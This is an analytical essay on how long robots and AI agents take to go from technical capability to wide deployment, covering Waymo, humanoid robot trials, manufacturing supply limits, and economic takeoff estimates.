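In 1987 a van built by Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich drove itself along an empty motorway at nearly 100 km/h. In 1995 a car from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98% of a 2,800-mile trip across the United States, while researchers worked the pedals. A taxi with the same steering ability would still have needed someone in the driver's seat for the whole trip, because a person had to steer for the other 2%, or about 50 miles.

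DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a series of races for driverless vehicles. In 2004 the best entry covered about 7 miles of a 142-mile desert course. Five vehicles finished a similar course in 2005, and six finished a test in mock city traffic in 2007. Google began its own project in 2009, and in 2015 one of its cars carried a blind man, Steve Mahan, through Austin with nobody else on board. The project became the company Waymo in 2016. In October 2020 Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area.

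The capability date depends on how one defines the job. It was 2015 for a single driverless ride on a chosen route, and about 2020 for a driverless taxi service in sunny suburbs with wide roads, 33 years after the van's motorway drive. No driverless taxi can yet go anywhere in any weather.

### Were the cars too expensive?

The spinning lidar on Google's early cars cost about $75,000. In 2017 Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said that designing its own lidar had cut the company's cost by 90%. The number of sensors also fell, from 29 cameras and 5 lidars in Waymo's fifth-generation system to 13 cameras and 4 lidars in the sixth, which it presented in 2024. Krafcik said in 2021 that a fully equipped car cost no more than a moderately equipped Mercedes S-Class, which suggests a figure somewhat above $100,000.

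Even early hardware prices probably did not keep driverless taxis off the road. Suppose a car and its equipment cost $200,000 and last five years, or $40,000 a year. Paying drivers $20 an hour for 16 hours a day would cost about $117,000 a year. A car with the $75,000 lidar could therefore have cost less than its drivers if it had been able to operate without them. Until 2020, however, most of Waymo's cars still carried a trained driver, so they saved nothing. The comparison leaves out cleaning, charging, mapping and the billions Waymo spent on development, but the gap is large enough to cover a good deal of that.

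Remote staff are the other large cost. They advise the driving software when it can't resolve a situation, such as a lorry blocking the street. In 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had about 1.5 operations workers per car. A taxi running 16 hours a day needs nearly three full-time drivers, so Cruise was saving some labour, though not much. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The figures are not directly comparable, because Cruise's probably included other support staff. But at Waymo's ratio, remote help adds less than a dollar to each car's hourly cost.

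Passengers did not wait for Waymo's prices to fall before using it. In spring 2025, a Waymo ride in San Francisco cost $20.43 on average, compared with $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft, according to the price-comparison company Obi. Waymo's ride numbers kept rising despite the higher price.

### How long did safety approval take?

Waymo began giving its own employees driverless rides around San Francisco in March 2022. California let it charge the public for driverless rides throughout the city at all hours in August 2023. Approval therefore added at most about 17 months of delay, and Waymo was still improving the cars during that time.

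Cruise received the same permission on the same day. In October 2023 one of its cars hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. That one accident put a company with thousands of staff out of the taxi business, even though its cars and sensors had not become more expensive.

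Regulators have a good reason to move slowly, because evidence about rare accidents takes a long time to collect. In 2016 researchers at RAND calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. Waymo's driverless cars took until the middle of 2026 to cover about that distance in total. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the evidence on them came sooner. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that in Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

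### Expansion, freeways and recalls

Once Waymo had permission and a working car, the number of cars began to matter more. It gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025. In May 2025 it had about 1,500 cars, which works out at about 24 rides per car per day. The cars must have been busy for much of the day, so more rides required more cars. At that time, Waymo planned to build only about 2,000 more by the end of 2026.

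By November 2026 the driverless taxi service was giving more than half a million rides a week. Weekly rides grew fivefold in the 11 months to April 2025 but only about twofold in the next 19 months, unless the true November number was well above half a million. Uber, by comparison, reported 3.5 billion trips and deliveries worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, or about 270 million a week, more than 500 times as many. Six years after the first public rides, driverless taxis still do far less than a tenth of taxi work.

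The capability date can differ by years between parts of one job, as freeway driving shows. Waymo did not offer driverless freeway rides to the public until November 2025, five years after it opened in Phoenix. A year later it offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. On 5 November 2026, three of its driverless cars drove into a construction zone in California. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

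California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November after incidents in construction zones, and Waymo stopped offering freeway rides everywhere, for the second time that year. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that similar incidents happened in May and that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo says that nobody was hurt in the construction-zone incidents and that its cars hit nothing. Its city rides continued. By the end of the month, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of them with no fix yet (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

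Making the cars cheaper would not have kept them out of the construction zone. They crashed less than people on average, but they lacked the ability to avoid such zones, which almost every licensed driver has. Shared software makes such a fault more serious because every Waymo car of the same type may make the same mistake. If one taxi driver ignores a road closure, the authorities can take away just that driver's licence. However, a software fix could return the whole Waymo fleet to service at once.

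### Industrial arms and warehouse robots

General Motors put the first industrial robot arm to work in 1961, unloading hot metal castings at a plant in New Jersey. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 3,000 robots in use worldwide in 1973, 66,000 in 1983 and 800,000 in 2003. The number grew about 36% a year from 1973 to 1983, 13% a year from 1983 to 2003, and 9% a year from 2003 to 2025, when it reached around 5 million.

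Robots are still concentrated in a few industries. Car and electronics makers buy nearly half of all new robots. In 2023 South Korea had 1,012 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, while the world average was 162.

Robots weld nearly all of a car's body, but people still do most of the final assembly. A welding robot repeats the same movement on stiff metal held in a clamp, while final assembly involves flexible cables, seals and trim that never lie in quite the same position. The price of robot arms, which fell slowly over the whole period, cannot explain the difference, because both jobs are often in the same factory, where wages and robot prices are similar. Cost matters more when comparing factories, because a small workshop that changes products every week has to pay for engineering again each time, while a car plant can spread that cost over hundreds of thousands of cars.

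Warehouse robots have spread faster. In 2012 Amazon paid $775 million for Kiva Systems, whose low, wheeled robots lift whole shelves and carry them to workers. Amazon had about 15,000 robots at the end of 2014 and a million by the middle of 2025, growth of nearly 50% a year. Amazon could add robots this fast partly because it built warehouses around them, with flat floors, markers to steer by and areas closed to people. It also owned the robot maker and the buildings and controlled the work, so it did not have to persuade anyone else to change.

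Those robots took over the walking, but people still picked most items off the shelves. Picking requires a machine to handle millions of different objects, many of them soft or packed tightly together. In 2025, 13 years after buying Kiva, Amazon introduced Vulcan, an arm with a sense of touch that the company said could handle about 75% of the types of item it stores. The delay was mostly because earlier robots couldn't do the picking.

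### What humanoids do in paid work

Companies shipped close to 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. About 30% of them went into real-world work, up from 16% in 2025, according to estimates by the market research firm IDC reported in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026). The rest went mainly to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and centres that collect training data. The 30% probably includes many trials. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) found only a handful of sites worldwide where humanoids do paid production work and someone has published measurements.

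One of the longest-running deployments of humanoid robots is at a warehouse in Georgia owned by the logistics company GXO. Digit, a two-legged robot made by the American company Agility, lifts plastic boxes called totes off wheeled robots and puts them on conveyor belts. GXO ran a trial in late 2023 and signed a commercial contract in June 2024, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). GXO says Digit has since moved more than 100,000 totes.

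钛媒体's *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026), an analysis of Agility's accounts, reports that the company's Digit robots took about 17 months to move 100,000 totes at a GXO site. That is about 196 totes a day for the whole site, while one person doing similar work usually moves several hundred in a shift. The average is weak evidence of Digit's top speed, since GXO may have run the robots for only part of the day or had few totes for them to move. But it shows that the robots had replaced little work.

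Agility plans to rent out the next version of its robot for about $8,500 a month, or $102,000 a year, according to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026). If the robot works 20 hours a day all year, the rent comes to about $14 an hour, less than half of the $30.50 an hour Agility gives as a worker's full cost, so the robot would break even at 46% of a person's speed. 钛媒体 calculates that at a fifth of a person's speed, each tote would cost 2.3 times as much as with human labour.

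The 20-hour day matters just as much. At the car-parts maker Schaeffler's plant in South Carolina, Digit has worked eight-hour shifts. At the planned rent, a robot working eight hours a day, five days a week costs $51 an hour and would have to be about 1.7 times as fast as a person to break even. Few customers have paid for Digit so far. Agility's revenue in 2025 was $1.8 million, equal to a year's planned rent for about 17 robots, and almost two thirds of it came from companies with ties to Agility.

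BMW used robots from another American company, Figure, to load sheet metal for welding at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 90,000 parts loaded in over 1,250 hours. The robot had to place three parts in each 84-second cycle, so it completed about 30,000 cycles, at an average of one every 150 seconds. The slower average is only a rough sign that the robot often fell behind or stood idle, because the line may have stopped for unrelated reasons.

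Figure also set targets of more than 99% accuracy and no human interventions per shift, but did not publish how often the robot met either. The robot's forearm, which packs motors and wiring into a small, hot space, broke down more than any other part.

Robot makers' claims about deployment need checking against their customers' accounts. In early 2025, Figure's chief executive described a "fleet" of robots doing complete operations for BMW. BMW told Fortune (2025) that a single robot was doing one limited chore, and that until March it had only practised outside production hours. A newer model, Figure 03, has since begun sorting parts into the order the assembly line needs. In August 2026, BMW's head of logistics said of the plant's humanoids that "they're still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

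The Chinese company Xiaomi tests its humanoid robots in its own car factory. *小米机器人亮出4个月“实习成绩单* (辛, 2026) reports that their success rate at placing nuts for assembly rose from 90.2% to 98% between March and July 2026, reaching one percentage point below the rate of human workers. On two newer tasks, sorting console covers and folding boxes, they succeeded 90% of the time. The robots keep to a 76-second cycle but still need human help, according to *Xiaomi ha convertido su fábrica de coches eléctricos en una escuela* (Parolari, 2026).

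None of these companies publishes the hours between failures, but Xiaomi's success rates allow a rough estimate. The figures in the table are based on an assumed rate of one attempt every 76 seconds.

| Success rate | Failures in an eight-hour shift | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (the newer tasks) | 38 | 13 minutes |
| 98% (placing nuts) | 8 | 1 hour |
| 99% (people placing nuts) | 4 | 2 hours |
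| 99.9% | 0.4 | 21 hours |

How often a robot needs human help depends on how many of its failures it can correct by itself. If it drops a nut and picks up another, as a person would, nobody has to intervene. According to Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026), Xiaomi reported in November that its robots had worked an eight-hour shift for the first time, sorting covers, and had met the day's production needs while correcting their own errors. Qué!'s *Los robots humanoides de Xiaomi ya trabajan 8 horas seguidas* (2026) mentions doubts about how much of the work in Xiaomi's video the robots did on their own.

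Softer materials slow robots down much more. Aitu, a Chinese company that automates sewing, has tested humanoid prototypes in clothing factories, where they pick up pieces of cloth and lay them out for a sewing machine. Its chief executive puts their efficiency at 20% to 30% of a worker's, according to 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成* (2026). At a trade fair in May, one of the robots took ten seconds to bring a piece of cloth to the table. Someone also has to change its hands for different steps.

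### Missing ability or high cost?

One way to tell whether price or a lack of capability is delaying a robot's use is to ask whether an employer would use it if it were free. Free Waymo cars would still be barred from California's freeways. A free humanoid that needs help every 13 minutes would still be a poor choice for a factory line, because each failure can stop the people and machines around it. In both cases the capability date has not arrived, so a slow fall in robot prices cannot explain the delay.

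A company can sometimes make up for a robot's slowness by buying more of them. If robots were free, four that each lay out cloth at a quarter of a worker's speed could replace the worker, as long as the factory had room and the robots rarely needed help. A lower price would therefore help with that job, but not at BMW's welding station, where a robot has to load the parts within 37 seconds and three slower robots cannot reach into the same space at once.

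By this test, most manual jobs are still waiting for ability, for three connected reasons.

The first is a shortage of training data. Developers could train language models on text that people had already written for other purposes, but few people record the movements and forces of their hands while they work. *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026) reports that Xiaomi trained its robot model on 100,000 hours of robot data. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on about 15 trillion tokens, which would take a person about 750 million hours to read at 250 words a minute. That is 7,500 times as many hours, although the two totals are not equivalent because an hour of robot data contains much more information than an hour of reading.

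Companies are trying to get around the shortage by paying people to steer robots by remote control, training robots in simulation, and filming people doing housework. Interesting Engineering reports that Figure, for example, plans to collect video from some of the 100,000 homes that a property company manages. Video is cheap to collect but does not record how hard a hand presses.

Touch is the second thing robots lack. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) explains that a robot distorts cloth if it grips too hard and drops it if it grips too gently. Tightening a screw also requires touch. 潮新闻 quotes Tan Dapeng, a mechanical engineer at Zhejiang University of Technology, who notes that a nut may be slightly misshapen, and an experienced mechanic feels this and adjusts the angle by hand.

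The third is reliability, which takes a long time to prove. To confirm that a robot fails only once in 1,000 hours, a company has to run robots for several thousand hours. Agility's fleet had logged about 65,000 hours across nine customer sites by September 2026. Those hours are enough to measure common faults, but not to show that a dangerous one, such as falling on a person, happens less than once in a million hours. At Schaeffler, Digit has worked behind a barrier because it could not detect people nearby.

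Robot prices can still affect the capability date indirectly. If a robot costs $12,500 instead of $100,000, a laboratory can buy eight times as many and collect data eight times as fast. If all 25,000 humanoids shipped in early 2026 worked 2,000 hours a year, they would record 50 million hours in that time, 500 times as much as Xiaomi used. Cheap hardware may therefore help most before the robots are useful, by making experiments affordable. How much it helps depends on whether more data of this kind produces the missing abilities, which nobody has yet shown for general manual work.

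The research firm Gartner predicts that fewer than 20 companies will have humanoid robots in regular production work in factories or supply chains by the end of 2028, according to Sellers. Gartner blames immature technology and poor value for money. Ben Armstrong, who studies manufacturing at MIT, adds that simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs more cheaply than humanoids, so humanoids may have to compete with equipment such as conveyor belts as well as with workers.

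### A robot that spread quickly

Robot vacuum cleaners went from capability to use much faster. Electrolux showed a prototype on television in 1996 and began selling a model in 2001 for more than $1,000. In September 2002 iRobot launched the Roomba at $199 and sold a million within about two years. By 2024 manufacturers were shipping around 20 million robot vacuums a year, according to IDC.

Price mattered here, but it fell because of a different design rather than years of growing production. Electrolux's robot used sonar to find its way. The first Roomba mostly bumped into things and turned, which covered the floor well enough if it ran for long enough. Accepting a slower and less thorough robot cut the price by more than 80% in about a year. With an experience curve that lowered prices by 15% a year, the same cut would have taken around ten years.

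The Roomba also had several things in common with software. It worked in almost any home without an engineer to install it, so every customer could buy the same product. The owner needed nobody's approval and did not have to reorganise anything beyond picking up a few cables. Mistakes did little harm, since a missed patch of floor could wait until the next day, and it did not matter if the robot took three times as long as a person. The only one of these advantages that a driverless taxi shares is that its customers need no installation.

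Even so, a million Roombas reached fewer than 1% of American homes, and vacuuming is a small part of housework. The Roomba was easy to adopt partly because its failures were mostly harmless, such as getting stuck under a sofa. A humanoid that could also clear the table and do the laundry would be far more useful, but a 35 kg robot could injure a child if it fell.

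## Once AI agents or robots pay for themselves, how fast can their numbers grow?

When machines become cheaper than the workers they could replace, buyers may want far more machines than anyone can supply. A developer can copy a language model in minutes, but each running copy takes up part of a chip, and each robot needs parts and a factory to assemble it. While machines are scarce, sellers can charge nearly as much as a worker would cost, so customers save little at first even if the machines are cheap to make.

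If the number of machines at work grows by a factor of g each year, the time needed to get from N0 machines to N is

supply lag = ln(N/N0) / ln(g)

This formula has the same form as the one for the cost lag. Going from 10,000 machines to 10 million takes about ten years if the number of machines doubles every year and about five if it quadruples.

### How fast is robot production growing?

Denain and Rivière asked how many robots the world could make if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assumed that money would be no obstacle and that ordinary managers, engineers and factory workers would run the expansion, without superhuman AI. They left out robots building other robots, which would probably speed up production after the first few waves. They started from robot output in 2025 and the trend since 2022.

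| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 4x |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2.3x |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 1.3x |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | 1.2x |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years | 1.1x |

If these trends continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids by 2031. Denain and Rivière consider that projection much more speculative than the others, because doubling output is easier at a few thousand robots than at a million, and few of today's buyers want humanoids for ordinary work. Four-legged robots are probably a better guide, since customers already use them for inspection and security. Growth can also speed up after a long plateau, as sales of robot arms did in the 2010s when Chinese manufacturing expanded.

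### What happens when demand jumps?

To estimate how much faster production could grow, Denain and Rivière looked at cases where a war suddenly raised demand for a complicated product. The last column shows the growth factor after the shock divided by the growth factor before it.

| Product | Growth per year before | Growth per year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25x | 2.8x | 2.2 |
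| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57x | 4.47x | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32x | 1.91x | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0x | 4.65x | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11x | 1.32x | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0x | 1.7x | 1.7 |

They concluded that a shock speeds up growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. That range excludes the largest speed-up, for the American rubber industry, which started from almost nothing, and the smallest, for drones. The same range of speed-ups would cut the doubling time to 5–8 months for four-legged robots and 10–16 months for the mature types.

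Denain and Rivière then imagined that the shock comes at the end of 2027, when humanoid makers are producing about 200,000 robots a year and output is doubling every nine months. Three years of growth at the faster rates would raise output to between 10 and 30 million humanoids a year.

The wartime record could overstate or understate how fast robot production can grow. Governments ordered car makers to switch to tanks and aircraft, and no robot company could give such an order. But a robot that could replace most manual workers might be worth far more to its buyers than any product in the table, and demand for it would not disappear when a war ended.

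### Factories and parts

Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think that a robot factory in China would take six to nine months if money were not a constraint, compared with the usual ten to twelve. In most Western countries it would take two years or more, but converting an existing car plant there would take six to ten months.

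One estimate of the factory space needed to build humanoids is based on Agility's RoboFab in the United States, which covers 70,000 square feet. The factory makes only 150 to 500 robots a year now, but its target is 10,000. The estimate assumes it will reach 60% of that target, or about 0.09 humanoids per square foot each year, close to a car plant's 0.1 cars per square foot. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

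Denain and Rivière estimate that these factories would employ 40,000 to 120,000 people, which looks low. RoboFab plans to have 500 staff, and with the same number of staff per square foot, these factories would employ nearly 800,000. Unitree's direct labour costs of about $280 per robot suggest about 190,000, if a worker costs $15,000 a year. But even 800,000 people would be a small part of the world's manufacturing workforce, so a shortage of factory workers is unlikely to limit robot production for long.

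Parts are a tighter limit. For each part, Denain and Rivière divided current world output by the number that a humanoid needs. Two kinds of reducer, the precise gearboxes in a robot's joints, would run out first. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, of which their humanoid uses six, and about 2 million cycloidal reducers, of which it uses four. Each supply would be enough for 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the number made in 2025. Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position, would each be enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year, and servo motors for about 4.5 million.

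These ceilings assume that humanoid makers buy the entire supply and that their robots are fairly simple. Human-like hands could require three or more times as many reducers per robot, and existing factories may be unable to make enough of the tiny ones that fit in fingers. But warehouses and light manufacturing may not need such hands, and some robots already do precise work with simple grippers.

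Manufacturers can expand reducer production more easily than chip production, because reducers need micrometre rather than nanometre accuracy and can be made without clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a shock. After a shock, they think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible.

### How many robots by the end of 2030?

Combining these limits, Denain and Rivière estimated yearly production rates three years after a shock at the end of 2027.

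| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Above 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | About 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The humanoid figures are lower than the wartime comparison suggests because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving only about two years of production at full speed. Drone production can grow sooner. Ukrainian makers started in small workshops, and output of small piloted drones passed 2 million a year.

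Humanoid output could reach the lowest range without a shock that speeds up growth. If output were 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 and kept doubling every nine months, it would reach 3.2 million a year by the end of 2030. But the supply of parts could make even that hard to reach. Four times today's output of planetary and cycloidal reducers would be enough for 2 million humanoids, or 1.5 million if other buyers kept buying as many as they do now. Reaching 3 million would take at least a sixfold increase, unless designers switched to other types of reducer.

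### Could car factories make a billion robots a year?

A much higher estimate comes from Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He suggested that converted car factories could make about a billion humanoids a year, perhaps in under five years. The estimate uses weight:

1. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at about 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg.
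2. A humanoid weighs about 80 kg, so the same weight would make about 1.7 billion robots.
3. If conversion is only 50% efficient, that leaves about 840 million, which Todd rounds to a billion.

Todd thinks there would be buyers for that many, because a thousandfold increase in production could cut the cost of a robot from $100,000 to $10,000. A $10,000 robot that worked around the clock for three years would cost about $0.40 an hour, and he expects the total to end up below $1 with maintenance, electricity and computing. Today's robots could not work that hard because their batteries and hands would not last.

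Weight is a poor measure of how many humanoids a car factory could make, because much of a car's weight is sheet metal and glass, while a humanoid packs dozens of motors, gears and sensors into a small body. Judged by floor space instead, at 0.09 humanoids per square foot against 0.1 cars, factories that now make 90 million cars would make about 80 million humanoids, a tenth of Todd's figure. Some of those factories would also have to keep making cars.

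Suppliers would have to grow even more than assembly plants. At six planetary and four cycloidal reducers per robot, building a billion humanoids a year would take 2,000 times the current output of both types of reducer. With a 2 kWh battery each, the robots would also use 2 billion kWh of batteries a year, equal to all current world production by Denain and Rivière's count. Todd recognised that some part, such as a sensor, might become the bottleneck, and asked people who know manufacturing to check whether conversion is feasible.

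This would also be faster than any of the wartime cases. Going from 10,000 robots a year, Todd's starting point, to a billion in five years requires tenfold growth every year. At the 4.65x annual growth of wartime synthetic rubber, it would take seven and a half years, and at the 2.8x of American fighter planes, about eleven.

In Todd's slower case, companies cannot use car factories, and the expansion involves 17 years of doubling. He guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than past expansions, but gives no detailed argument for those numbers. His estimate is best read as a rough upper limit on what existing industry could do if every supplier kept pace.

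### How fast is the capacity to run AI growing?

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart note in the November 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief* that these signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

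The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than the raw computing power of all the chips in use. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reported that capacity grew 4.6x while computing power grew 2.6x. The two differ because agents have long sessions, and the chips running them often spend more time fetching data from memory than doing arithmetic. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's total memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can fetch data, was growing 4.1x a year while computing power grew 3.4x.

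At 4.6x a year, capacity doubles about every five and a half months, only slightly faster than humanoid output has been doubling. Their starting points differ far more, because the world already has millions of AI chips.

Robot makers can at first outbid other buyers for reducers, but AI chip makers have less room to expand this way. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor production. Because AI companies already buy nearly all of this memory, further growth depends on new production lines.

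### How many workers could those chips replace?

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents could run on the AI chips shipped from 2025 to 2027. They used forecasts of memory shipments to calculate the number of chips that manufacturers could produce, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, the same total as 4.2 people working 40 hours each.

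For comparison, Epoch AI earlier calculated that the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could generate 6 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6 if each request contained 25,000 tokens. With requests of 128,000 tokens, the rate fell to 500 million. At 35 tokens a second per agent, the slowest speed that Epoch AI thought users would accept, that is enough for 14 million to 170 million agents.

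Both estimates assume that every chip runs agents, although companies also need chips to train models and run experiments. The last column assumes that only a fifth of the chips go to paid work, a share Li and Bye use to estimate revenue.

| Chips and model | Agents running at once | Equivalent in full-time workers' hours | With a fifth of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell chips sold by end of 2025, Kimi K2.6 | 14–170 million | 60–720 million | 12–144 million |
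| All AI chips shipped 2025–2027, frontier models | 30–170 million | 140–700 million | 28–140 million |
| All AI chips shipped 2025–2027, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion | 8 billion | 1.6 billion |

The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers, so even the frontier models could run for about 0.25 to 1.5 times as many hours as those people work. But this counts the time agents spend running, not the work they finish. An agent may do a person's day of work in ten minutes, or run all night and produce nothing its owner can use. Data centres may also take longer to build than the chips that go in them.

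Finding buyers may be harder than supplying the agents. Li and Bye calculate that a fifth of the chips, at current prices, would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading AI companies' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 even if it kept growing fivefold each year. Dividing the $2.6 to $5.3 trillion by the 28 to 140 million workers in the table gives roughly $19,000 to $190,000 for one worker's yearly hours. At the upper end, an agent that worked no faster than a person would often cost more than a human worker, so companies could sell all this capacity only if agents are much faster or prices fall.

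### How much delay does supply add?

Suppose that AI agents and humanoids both become good and cheap enough to pay for themselves at the end of 2027. Suppose also that a billion people do knowledge work and two billion do physical work, and that the goal is to supply a tenth of each kind of work.

A tenth of knowledge work is 100 million workers' hours. The chips shipped by then could run enough frontier models to supply 28 to 140 million workers' hours. If capacity grew 3.4x a year, limited chip supply would delay deployment at that scale by up to about a year. Matching the hours of all one billion knowledge workers would take one and a half to three years. Cheaper models could supply those hours from the first day if they were good enough.

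Doing a tenth of physical work would take 100 million robots if each worked two shifts and so replaced two people. The table assumes that a robot lasts five years and that makers are producing 200,000 a year when the shock comes.

| Growth in humanoid output | Time to 100 million working robots |
|---|---|
| Tenfold every year, as Todd's estimate requires | About 3 years |
| To 7.5 million a year by the end of 2030, then doubling every year | About 6 years |
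| To 2.25 million a year by the end of 2030, then 30% a year | About 13.5 years |

The second and third rows start from the middle of Denain and Rivière's "plausible" and "clearly achievable" ranges. Todd says many large companies have sustained the 30% rate. For physical work as a whole, a reasonable estimate of the delay from supply alone is therefore 6 to 14 years, if robots do not speed up their own production.

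The delay would be much shorter for a single job if the first robots all went to it. About 1.8 million people work in American warehousing, so a tenth of that work would take 90,000 robots, less than six months of output at 200,000 a year. If the first capable robot were a new design, its maker would also need a new factory, which would add six to nine months or more.

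## What would a gap between cognitive and physical automation mean for takeoff?

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to transforming the economy or far exceeding people. If AI masters office work years before robots master manual work, takeoff would probably begin with an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. An industrial explosion, in which robots and automated factories build more robots and factories, would follow. The earlier estimate of 6 to 14 years to supply robots for a tenth of physical work did not include the industrial explosion, which could shorten that time considerably.

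*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025), a self-described rough research note, argues that physical automation will start later because cognitive work is easier to automate. AI research needs a narrower range of skills than physical work, there is far more recorded data on how people do it, and it happens entirely on computers.

They also expect physical automation to proceed more slowly. They estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles at least every year, while robot technology takes one to four years to double. The loop is slower too, because building more robots takes far longer than copying a model.

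The robot figure comes from Goldman Sachs's estimates for humanoids, and its fast end depends on the one-year fall of 40%. Unitree's cost per four-legged robot fell by 16% a year, a rate at which costs halve in about four years. At the 3% a year typical of industrial arms, halving takes 23 years. The difference in speed is therefore probably larger than Davidson and Hadshar suggest.

### People directed by AI

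The first stage of the industrial explosion that Davidson and Hadshar describe needs no robots. AI that has mastered cognitive work directs human manual workers, who might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that it can watch and advise them. It also reorganises factories and coordinates large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain in physical output by multiplying three factors.

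| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2x | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3x | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2x | Office workers switch to manual jobs |

The product is 12, which they round to about 10.

This is probably too high. Productive firms often have better equipment or a better location, which advice from AI cannot supply. In the third part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, credits AI with closing only about a third of the productivity gap between factories. If the world has a billion knowledge workers and two billion manual workers, as assumed earlier, moving every knowledge worker into manual work adds only 50% to the manual workforce.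 Faster workers also need more materials, so a bricklayer who works twice as fast needs twice as many bricks.

A reader quoted in the comments on *The industrial explosion*, a forum copy of the essay, made the opposite objection. The estimate assumes that productivity follows a normal distribution, but the best workers may be many times more productive than the average. The gain could then be larger, if AI can pass on what makes those workers good. It seems plausible that AI could pass on how to plan a job, but less plausible that it could pass on the feel of a tool.

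### Robots that build robots

People can work only so efficiently, so Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to drive the next stage. A network of robots, factories and mines, rather than any single robot, would produce everything needed to build another network like it. They estimate in two ways how long the first doubling would take.

The first estimate compares what factories produce in a year with the value of their buildings and machines. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the essay prints billions by mistake), so it would take about two years to produce as much value as its capital is worth. Davidson and Hadshar think that better management by AI could cut this to a year or less.

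The second estimates how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average worker's productivity would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But robot makers would soon need new factories, which they cannot build in weeks. Allowing for construction time raises the estimate to one or two years, and cheap AI engineering lowers it to about one year.

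The essay's main text gives a final estimate of roughly a year, while its appendix ends with "a few years". Both figures assume that owners reinvest everything the robots produce. In the comments, one author noted that people now reinvest only about 20% of output, and that doublings would take five times as long if this continued.

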